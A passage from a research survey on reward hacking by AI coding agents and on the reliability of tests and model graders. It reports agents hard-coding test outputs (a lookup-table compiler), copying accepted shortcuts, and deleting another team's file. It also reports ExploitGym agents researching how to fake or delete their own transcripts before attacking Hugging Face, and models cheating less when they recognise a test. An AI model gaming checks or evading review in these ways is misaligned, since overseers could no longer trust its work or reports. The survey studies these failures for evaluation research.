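A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to a live product.

These rates are much lower than those in *ImpossibleBench* mainly because most real tests can be passed honestly. If tests contradict the task in one session out of fifty, and an agent games half of those sessions, the overall rate is 1%. *EVILGENIE* shows the same effect within one benchmark, where Codex gamed one of 145 sound problems but four of nine flawed ones.

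The studies also count different things. *ImpossibleBench* counts every gamed pass, however minor, while Transluce's headline figures include only cases that meet the severe threshold. Monitor evasion includes merging code without approval, which benchmark tests wouldn't detect, but it might not include hiding a special case in the code. Transluce's grader could also have missed cases, as graders did on the larger tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. So 1.9% is a reasonable guide to how often agents seriously weaken review in sessions like these, but it isn't an estimate of all gaming.

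The gap between SWE-chat and Transluce's own sessions is harder to explain because the users, projects and models all differed. Zhang warns against comparing models, since each one handled a different, non-random set of sessions. A team can't safely assume that either rate applies to its own work.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, of which a model labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. Public complaints like these can't be converted into a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident.

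### When agents see an accepted shortcut

A team's past decisions can also affect what an agent does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a preprint by a Harvard Business School researcher, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), the programming exercises contained a defective test that the agents could report and were told not to work around.

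In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted shortcut gamed the test, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect carried over to a new problem with no record of earlier submissions. On that problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted shortcut gamed the test, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Rejecting shortcuts offered limited protection, since 34% of agents still gamed the test after an AI reviewer had rejected one.

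When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% gamed the test in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. A teammate's example seems to have strengthened a tendency that the acceptance rule had already produced.

*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) looked for the same effect in a more familiar setting, with one agent working on one small project. Two tests for a tax calculation implied a rate of 15%, and a third required an answer that no single rate could give. In some versions, the project already contained a special case written to satisfy a test, with a comment recording its approval. In 200 runs of Claude Code, no agent added a special case of its own, but in the 80 runs where the code already had one, no agent removed it.

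With no copying in 80 runs, the true rate in that set-up is probably below about 4%. That is far from 94%, but the trials differed. Mawer's agents found their example in old code, while Vaid's saw a record of teammates' submissions and the verdicts on them. Mawer also used only two models, both from Anthropic. Newsroom America reports that in Vaid's experiments another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, saw an accepted shortcut 84 times and recognised every time that the test was faulty, while other models were much more susceptible. The choice of model could therefore explain much of the difference.

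Agents can find and spread shortcuts that no researcher planted. In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) reports on 100 Gemini agents that Google DeepMind set to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the exploit spread in 27 minutes. Although the agents had been told not to cheat, 14% did, and about a quarter reported the problem.

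### Do the newest models game less?

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, TechRadar, December 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. The data come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public results from the AI safety company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was using.

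OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1%, Grok 4.7 had 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results. Not every new model has a low rate. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan tested in November, cheated in 18.6% of runs.

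A low score may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

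Across all of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two had tied on Gray Swan's benchmark. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary programming task. These experiments were quick and tentative, but they are a reason to doubt that a model that cheats a few per cent of the time on one benchmark will cheat as rarely elsewhere.

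### Acting on beliefs about the scorer

An agent's behaviour can depend on what it expects a check to do, even when that expectation is wrong. The evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR examined the agents' records and reasoning in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

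The benchmark asked agents to capture a "flag", a piece of text that proves a successful attack. Many agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also check whether they had captured it in the intended way. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

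The agents expected their methods to be reviewed, so they researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and got some of those techniques working in prototype. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

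## Agents that pass honest tests and miss the task

An agent can also fall short without gaming anything, as when it fixes the date parser but forgets the help page. The shortfall can be much larger when tests can check only part of what the user wants. For example, in *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), all of Microsoft, asked agents to rebuild the data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components. The original was about 5,800 lines of code for the web framework React, and the agents had to recreate it for a different framework, Angular. The instructions asked for a reusable library of separate components that other programmers could put into their own applications, and ruled out "monolithic demos".

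The check consisted of 222 tests run in a web browser, for example clicking a column header and checking how the rows change. The original React table passes all 222, so a faithful copy would too. Agents never saw the test code. Running the tests showed them only each test's name and whether it passed, which left little room to write code tailored to particular tests.

A library runs only when an application calls it, so the tests used a demo application that the agent wrote. The tests could check whether the demo sorted rows correctly, but not whether the sorting code came from the library.

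### Perfect scores and unused libraries

Ma and colleagues used GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model did the job three times without the tests and three times with them, under instructions that called the tests a development aid and "not the goal". Each model did it three more times under looser instructions that omitted this warning and told the agent to stop once the tests passed and it had covered the task's requirements.

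The researchers then examined row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation in each finished table. They counted a feature as faulty if the library had no working version of it, or if the demo used its own copy instead of the library's version.

| Condition (three runs per model) | Claude: tests passed | Claude: faulty parts out of 12 | GPT: tests passed | GPT: faulty parts out of 12 |
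|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 |
| Tests, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 | 221, 222, 161 | 6 |
| Tests, looser instructions | 222, 222, 222 | 4 | 222, 221, 221 | 10 |

Without the tests, agents produced real but incomplete libraries. With the tests, eleven of the twelve runs scored 221 or 222, but five of the six GPT runs and two of the six Claude runs left parts of the library unused or missing. One GPT run produced a single 1,758-line file instead of a library, yet its closing message described "standalone table primitives" with sorting, selection and resizing.

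To confirm that the bypassed parts of the library were unused, the researchers ran an ablation: they replaced a library function with one that does nothing and ran the tests again. In one GPT run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after the library's resizing code was disabled. In a Claude run that had also passed all 29, 12 failed after the same change. Disabling any of the twelve parts that demos had bypassed changed no test results, while disabling each of three parts that demos did use made between 7 and 15 tests fail.

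A customer might get some use out of the bypassed parts, which existed in the library as code that looked complete. But the browser tests had never run that code, so 222 passes were no evidence that it worked. The other eight faulty parts had no working version in the library, and all eight came from runs with the looser instructions.

The 161 in the table comes from a GPT run that had the tests but did not use them. The agent looked at the test tool's help text once, wrote a library, and finished in about nine minutes. When the researchers tested that library afterwards, it scored about the same as the libraries from runs without tests. Ma and colleagues conclude that tests change what agents build only when the agents use them. One run is weak evidence for this, but the agents' notes are consistent with it. A GPT agent without tests planned "reusable pieces rather than a demo", while one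 with tests planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

Claude also delivered less when it had tests, even in runs where the library stayed in use. All three of its libraries from the runs without tests included the packaging file needed for publication and at least ten test files that Claude wrote. None of its six runs with tests produced either.

### How far eighteen runs can go

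The study covers one task, with three runs for each combination of model and condition, so its percentages are weak evidence of how common the problem is. The comparison with the runs without tests is also uneven, because those agents wrote no demo. The researchers wrote one for each library and connected it to the library's code, so the agents had no chance to bypass their own libraries, and the zeros in the first row are less impressive than they look. One of those libraries had no code for moving around the table with the arrow keys, and the audit still recorded no fault. The handwritten demos also affected the scores. Correcting one lowered a GPT run's score from 170 to 148.

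The researchers also gave a prepared set of React demo pages to the agents with tests, so the tests weren't the only difference between the groups. Those pages may have caused some of the shift towards building demos.

Ma and colleagues mostly blame the agents. They argue that a competent engineer would know that a demo exists to exercise the library, and would choose a suitable way to test it without being told. They leave open whether the agents knowingly took a shortcut or failed to notice the problem. But the check also had a gap, which looks fairly easy to close. The researchers could have connected their own demo to each finished library, as they did for the runs without tests, and run the same 222 tests on the result. The missing and broken parts would then have lowered the score.

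The tests did help with the behaviour they covered. Even the best library written without them failed 33 tests. A developer who removed the tests because of this study would probably get a library that was more faithful to the task but had more bugs.

### Features that work alone and fail together

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) looked for a related failure on 30 large programming tasks. The tasks ranged from a parser for the data format JSON, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that mostly tried one feature at a time. Held-out tests combined features that the specification required. For a database, separate visible tests might join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a held-out test would do all three in one query.

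The benchmark's main measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

Δ = s_visible − s_held-out

The reference solutions pass both sets, so a program that fully follows the specification has a gap of zero. Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI made about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode. Most runs passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores differed widely. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had added.

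These held-out tests found much more than the ones in *EVILGENIE*, which added little beyond what model graders found. This is probably because *EVILGENIE* took its held-out tests from the same set as the visible ones.

The gap tended to be larger on larger programs. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that one run in ten exceeds, and found that it rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The fit has an R² of 0.21, so size alone is a poor guide to the gap on any particular task.

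Size may not be the real cause either. Tasks under 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average, and tasks over 25,000 lines have 54, so coverage falls from about one test per 100 lines to one per 840. A team that added tests as its program grew might see a much flatter trend. Zhao and colleagues similarly propose that the possible interactions between features multiply faster than the tests do.

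### Searching for a better score

In these experiments, an outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code and selected which version to work from next. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. Linear improves the code step by step and returns the last version. Autoresearch also works step by step but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE builds a tree of versions and branches from the one that looks most promising.

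None of the three reliably reduced the gap. Claude Code had a gap of roughly 43–48 points with each. Codex got its best held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, whereas OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Longer searches didn't close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew.

The clearest example of selection doing harm comes from writing a C compiler. During an AIDE search, Codex wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later, it ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The new program recognised each visible test and printed the stored output, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE chose it over the real compiler because its visible score was higher.

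### Gaming or inability?

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap". The lookup table was reward hacking, but they report that deliberate exploits like it were rare. Most failures looked more like the database case, where they say the agent wasn't deliberately hacking.

Another explanation for those failures is that the models, especially the weaker ones, can't yet build large systems whose parts work together. The visible tests would then simply be easier, because they check single features while the held-out tests check combinations. This fits the results by model, since weaker and stronger models had nearly the same visible scores but the weaker ones did much worse on the held-out tests.

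One experiment helps to separate the two explanations. Zhao and colleagues added tests of feature combinations to the visible set and left the held-out tests unchanged. If agents could build an integrated system but had no reason to, the new tests should have narrowed the gap by giving them a reason. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, although that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each counts for nine points in a single run. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks. Agents on those tasks had a clear reason to make the parts work together and apparently still couldn't.

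The gap is also a poor measure of how good a program is. Suppose an agent raises its visible score from 50% to 100% and its held-out score from 40% to 60%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 40, but the program is better. A program that fails every test has no gap, and some of the C compilers with a gap of zero didn't work. The held-out score is usually more useful to a developer than the gap.

The study did not include runs without visible tests. If agents did worse on the held-out tests when they could see the visible ones than when they couldn't, that would be good evidence that the visible tests had misled them. The lookup table shows this happening in one search, where the held-out score fell from 43% to zero, but nobody knows whether it happens in a typical run.

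Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developer had used a suite of more than 900 C programs as the target, and the compiler passed them all. On the benchmark, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In most of the failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program, such as one with a `break` outside any loop, instead of reporting an error. The original suite did not test invalid programs. The held-out score is also somewhat inflated, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from that same suite. If the compiler passed all of those, it passed about two-thirds of the other 149.

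Whether any of this counts as reward hacking depends on the definition. Ma and colleagues reject the term for their own results because their tests were sound. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) applies the term to any program that meets the stated requirements while defeating what the stakeholder intended, whether or not the agent was trying to cheat. *The Verification Horizon* lists "visible-test overfitting" separately from tampering and retrieval. In one case, an agent working on the date library Carbon noticed which conversion settings the tests used and added a branch that depended on those settings. The branch could be a shortcut or a reasonable inference about what the maintainers wanted.

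The distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ. Better tests can redirect an agent that can do the whole job, but one that can't needs a smaller job, more help or a stronger model.

### What maintainers would accept

Open-source projects offer another way to check whether code that passes its tests is good enough to accept. Programmers submit changes to a project as pull requests, and its maintainers routinely decide which ones to merge.

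In METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. The four that passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had problems with documentation or formatting. METR estimated that fixing them would take 26 minutes on average, on tasks that had taken the original developers about 80 minutes, so the agent had saved some work, but much less than passing the tests would suggest.

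In a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Five models wrote the code, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, without knowing which changes were human-written and which were AI-written.

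The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human changes, so rejection doesn't necessarily mean a change is bad. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Averaged over the models, the share of issues with a mergeable change was 24 percentage points lower than the share with a change that passed the tests.

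Many rejections concerned code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. More seriously, some changes broke other parts of the project, and some didn't fix the reported problem even though the tests passed.

The study's conditions disadvantaged the agents in some ways and helped them in others. The agents got one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. But the maintainers agreed to ignore missing tests, a fault METR had found in every passing change it reviewed in 2025.

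It's harder to say whether the problem is shrinking. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference was only weakly significant and mostly disappeared when METR counted only the models that had led the field at release. The blog Entropic Thoughts reanalysed the data and concluded that models hadn't become better programmers for over a year. Five models are too few to support such a strong claim. The newest dates from 2025, so we can't use METR's results to determine how often maintainers would accept work from the models of late 2026.

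### Requirements that come up in review

Maintainers often ask for things that aren't in the issue. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* notes that experienced developers fill in missing requirements using their knowledge of the organisation, which agents often lack. If missing knowledge were the whole problem, telling the agent the requirement would solve it.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *SWE-Gate*. They collected requirements from real code reviews and used a language model to build 303 repair tasks around them in 75 Python projects. Each task has one set of tests for the bug and another for the review requirement. In one task, a function for exporting data silently accepts types it can't handle. The repair has to raise an error, and the review requirement is that the error message names the unsupported type.

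Four models attempted every task twice, once with the requirement in writing and once without it.

| Model | Fixed the bug: not told / told | Fixed the bug and met the requirement: not told / told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% / 74.9% | 41.3% / 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% / 61.7% | 36.3% / 39.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% / 66.7% | 38.0% / 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% / 9.2% | 3.3% / 4.3% |

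When the agents didn't know the requirement, about half of their successful bug fixes broke it. When they had it in writing, 221 of 644 successful fixes (34.3%) still broke it, so missing information explains only part of the failure. GPT-5.5 did best of the four, but 29.5% of its successful fixes broke a requirement it had been given.

The extra requirement also seemed to make the bug harder to fix. GPT-5.4-mini's bug-fix rate was 10 percentage points lower when it was given the requirement. Each model made only one attempt per task in each condition, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

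He and colleagues kept only tasks in which a natural-looking fix could pass the bug's tests and still break the requirement. Many real bugs don't allow such a fix, so the 34.3% is better evidence that agents neglect stated requirements than an estimate of how often they do so in everyday work.

### Tests that reject correct work

False rejections were one of two reasons OpenAI gave for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it introduced in 2024 after experts screened unfair tasks out of the original SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems.

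In 35.5% of them, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make a tool read Python's type hints when drawing diagrams. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

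OpenAI audited the problems most likely to have flaws, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, had serious flaws. An agent that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

In METR's study, maintainers reviewed a few changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but the sample is small, and OpenAI checked whether a test could reject a good solution, while METR checked whether it had rejected one. If an agent's solution is bad, a bad test that fails it hasn't rejected a valid change.

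OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers in training. Given a few hints, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original fixes, sometimes word for word. A test that fails nearly every fair solution mostly rewards this memorization, which makes it misleading for comparing models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task didn't ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release history.

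OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space while its hidden test expected two. OpenAI's audit also found tests that let incomplete work pass. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and OpenAI's automated review did so in 4.1%.

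The best models were passing 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro by then. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least a tenth of the benchmark must consist of tasks that these models passed and OpenAI considers broken. Some of these passes probably came from weak tests or lucky guesses about what a hidden test checked for. Others may have come from copying, since Cursor's audit had found agents retrieving the original fixes on this benchmark.

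## Language models as graders and reviewers

Tests can check only what someone has expressed in code. A test can check how `parse_date` reads 03/04/2026, but it would be hard to write one that decides whether the corrected help page will make sense to a British customer. A language model can read the page and give a verdict. Teams also use model graders to judge code that has no tests, and to look for gaming in work that has passed its tests.

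Most model graders are ordinary language models given a prompt that contains the task, the work to be judged and instructions for judging it. The instructions are often a rubric, which lists criteria or describes what earns each score. The model returns a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between candidates, sometimes with an explanation.

The verdict depends heavily on what the scaffold shows the grader. The grader may be able to spot a special case from the final code alone, but it needs the transcript of the run to detect a copied fix. A screenshot shows how a web page looks when it loads, but not whether its buttons work.

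### Asking for explanations and fixes

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) measured both kinds of error. It used more than 700 small tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a set of algorithms with known bugs), each paired with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models read one program at a time and judged, without running any code, whether it met the task's requirement. The shortest prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program as well.

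| HumanEval, shortest prompt / longest prompt | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 73.2% | 2.4% / 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 36.0% | 2.4% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 34.1% | 8.5% / 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 48.8% | 6.7% / 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 84.1% | 17.1% / 6.1% |

With GPT-4o, the longest prompt led to four fewer false acceptances and 77 more false rejections, out of 164 buggy and 164 correct programs. This looks more like a stricter threshold than a better ability to tell good code from bad, which could have lowered one error rate without raising the other. If the model in effect gives each program a suspicion score and rejects those above a cut-off, lowering the cut-off rejects more buggy programs but also more correct ones.

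The prompts asked for the verdict first, so the models gave it before writing any explanation. Just being asked to explain and fix a fault seems to have been enough to move the threshold.

Developers sometimes want a stricter threshold. If an agent succeeds on 10% of its attempts and can retry without limit until the grader passes its work, about 77% of passes would be correct at GPT-4o's error rates with the shortest prompt. With the longest prompt, nearly all passes would be correct, though the agent would need many more attempts. But if the grader's findings go back to the agent as instructions, each false rejection becomes an instruction to repair code that already works.

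Jin and Chen classified the explanations for 4,190 false rejections. In 48.2%, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would make the program fail. In 14.1%, it added a requirement. For example, a grader might reject `parse_date` for not accepting month names when the task didn't ask for them. In 13.2%, the model claimed a boundary error, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and in 11.7% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

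The explanations were also unreliable when the verdict was right. When models correctly rejected a buggy program, they nearly always described the symptom correctly, but named the right type of bug only 38–75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 61 explanations, and in 93% of those it rejected a program while arguing that the program was correct. (GPT-4o also did the classifying here, so these counts depend on a model grader too.)

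Jin and Chen checked whether the rejections were justified by running each proposed fix alongside the original program. If both passed the tests and gave the same outputs, or if only the original passed, they reversed the rejection. Averaged over the five models, false rejection on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while false acceptance rose slightly for most models. Most of the proposed fixes to correct programs had therefore repaired nothing. This method is less useful in practice because it relied on the benchmark's own tests, and a team with tests that good would have less need for the grader.

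The models are old by late-2026 standards and couldn't run code. Some rejections may also have been reasonable, because a short written requirement can allow behaviour that differs from the reference program's.

### Newer models and subtler mistakes

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten newer models at Amazon, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They used code that agents had submitted as finished while working through sequences of requests on real Python projects. Each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one for the same request, written by the same model in another attempt. Hidden tests based on the projects' own tests determined which implementations were correct.

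The models were right 53% of the time. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, accepted fewer wrong ones but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. So the choice of model mostly changed how strict the review was, much as the prompt did in Sydney.

A reviewer this lenient adds little information. In the best case consistent with these results, a reviewer that accepts 80% of wrong work would accept 95% of correct work. If 60% of an agent's submissions are correct, about 64% of those the reviewer accepts will be correct. A rejection is more informative, since only about 27% of rejected submissions will be correct.

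These reviewers probably did worse than the older Sydney models because the mistakes were harder to find. Researchers had planted many of the Sydney bugs, while every mistake in Cuadron and Gupta's set was one that the agent that made it had failed to notice. Unclear wording in the specifications is unlikely to explain a result this close to chance, because two models working from the text alone solved 78% of them between the two. Still, models wrote the specifications, so some of the "wrong" implementations may be fair readings of an unclear request.

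### The case for model graders

Some faults are much easier to see because the agent leaves a plain record of them. A grader can read that an agent deleted a failing test or searched the web for the original fix, without having to work out what hundreds of lines of code will do. This probably helps explain why model graders detected gaming better than held-out tests did in *EVILGENIE*.

*The Verification Horizon* describes how Qwen used such records in training. A monitor checked the full record of each run for suspicious behaviour, such as opening the page with the original fix, and reduced the reward when it found any. A model regularly reviewed samples of new runs, and the team added any new shortcuts it found to the monitor's list.

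Averaged over three SWE-bench variants, the share of tasks that the model passed with flagged behaviour fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it passed without flagged behaviour rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a team that looked only at test results would have thought the monitor made the model worse. These figures rely on the same monitor to flag behaviour, so the 0.6% excludes any shortcut that it couldn't recognise.

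Models can also find ordinary bugs that people miss. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites 2024 work by McAleese and colleagues, in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than unaided humans. People preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code had naturally occurring errors. The models also reported bugs that did not exist, but a human working with a model reported fewer of these than the model alone.

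Monperrus (2026) goes further in *The End of Code Review*, arguing that agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and Monperrus argues that reviewers tend to approve large AI-written changes because the code looks right and the tests pass. The paper reports no new experiments. Its criticism of human review may well be correct, but Cuadron and Gupta's results cast serious doubt on replacing human reviewers with agents, at least when the reviewer has to find subtle mistakes by judging a finished implementation.

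### Simple and elaborate rubrics

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested whether models grade better when given a more elaborate rubric or when the job is split into steps. It compared five models' scores with expert scores on four kinds of work: school essays, answers to biology questions, chatbots' responses to harmful requests, and records of agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software.

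The simplest method used a single prompt containing the task, the work and one rubric. In the more elaborate methods, a model rewrote the rubric in more detail, the grader scored criteria separately, or a program called DSPy searched for a prompt that gave better scores on artificial examples. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert score, as a percentage of the scale.

| Work graded | Single rubric | Rewritten rubric | Separate criteria | Tuned prompt |
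|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 13.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 20.2 |
| Biology answers | 12.0 | 12.9 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 9.8 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 46.9 |
| Records of DNA orders | 3.8 | 13.3 | 8.6 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best on every task. The small differences on essays and biology could be due to chance, but the elaborate methods did much worse on harmful requests and DNA orders. Dev and colleagues suspect that the tuned prompts fit the artificial examples too closely, which would be an example of Goodhart's law affecting the grader itself.

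RAND's headline figure, that a single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, mainly measures the benefit of a better model. It compares the tested models with older or smaller models that also used a single rubric. The table is better evidence for simpler grading, though there were exceptions among weaker models. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on biology fell from 26.3% to 15.5% when it checked each required item separately.

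GPT-4.1 with a single rubric also did slightly better on essays than three people without special expertise, and about as well as another three on biology. RAND estimated that it cost less than a thousandth as much. None of the four datasets involved judging whether code was correct, so the study is only indirect evidence about code review. The study also didn't test the graders on work that had been optimised to score well with them.

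### Training a model against its grader

The Qwen Team optimised against its graders on web page tasks. Code for a web page can run without errors and still produce an ugly layout or a button that doesn't work. According to *The Verification Horizon*, Qwen's rubric for these tasks averages 25.9 items per task. Functional requirements make up 38% of the items, and the rest cover things such as content, appearance and layout.

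A grader that read the code and screenshots with this rubric ranked eight models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.81–0.91. It agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons, though ties may account for part of the disagreement. Many of its errors cancel out in a ranking, which averages over hundreds of tasks, but they matter much more in training, where the model is rewarded for individual pages.

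When Qwen trained a model against graders that saw only code and fixed screenshots, the model's outputs kept getting longer as it added more styling and program code, which raised its scores. The graders could see code for a drop-down menu but couldn't reliably tell whether the menu would open. Code that only appeared to meet another checklist item could therefore earn a higher score, and training reinforced writing such code.

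Qwen instead used a grader that operated the page. One model planned a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and software carried them out in a real browser and recorded the results. Another model then scored frames from the recording, together with the code, against the rubric. If a menu doesn't open, the failure is visible in the recording, and extra code for the menu adds little to the score. With this grader, output length stayed stable during training and the model reached higher test scores.

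This is good evidence that watching code run makes a grader harder to game. The new grader was still given the source code, so the improvement didn't come from hiding it. Qwen also used the grader to choose the best of four attempts for further training, which raised another model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84. This is some evidence that the gains weren't confined to the grader's own scores. But the grader plans every action before the first click, so it can't check something odd that appears halfway through, and it may never touch a broken part of the page.

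### Comments, names and other cues

The comments and variable names an agent writes can change a grader's verdict on its code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), researchers added misleading cues to correct and incorrect programs for 200 tasks in each of several programming languages. Comments that appealed to an authority or declared the code correct generally made graders more favourable. So did longer variable names, and lengthening them from two characters was enough to have an effect. The problem persisted when the researchers tried to correct it.

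Cues in the grader's prompt have similar effects. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked models to choose the better of two pieces of code, then added cues to the prompt without changing the code. A GPT-based grader's accuracy at choosing between generated tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when the prompt contained distracting material. Other cues raised accuracy when they favoured the correct answer and lowered it when they favoured the wrong one. A team that tests its grader with only one arrangement of cues and answers could therefore overestimate its accuracy by chance.

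An agent can mislead a grader without intending to. A model that habitually writes confident comments will get higher scores because of them, and training against a grader that scores such comments highly could strengthen the habit. In *ImpossibleBench*, a grader wrongly accepted a "backward compatibility" excuse, which suggests that explanations in a transcript can also raise scores.

### Do graders prefer their own code?

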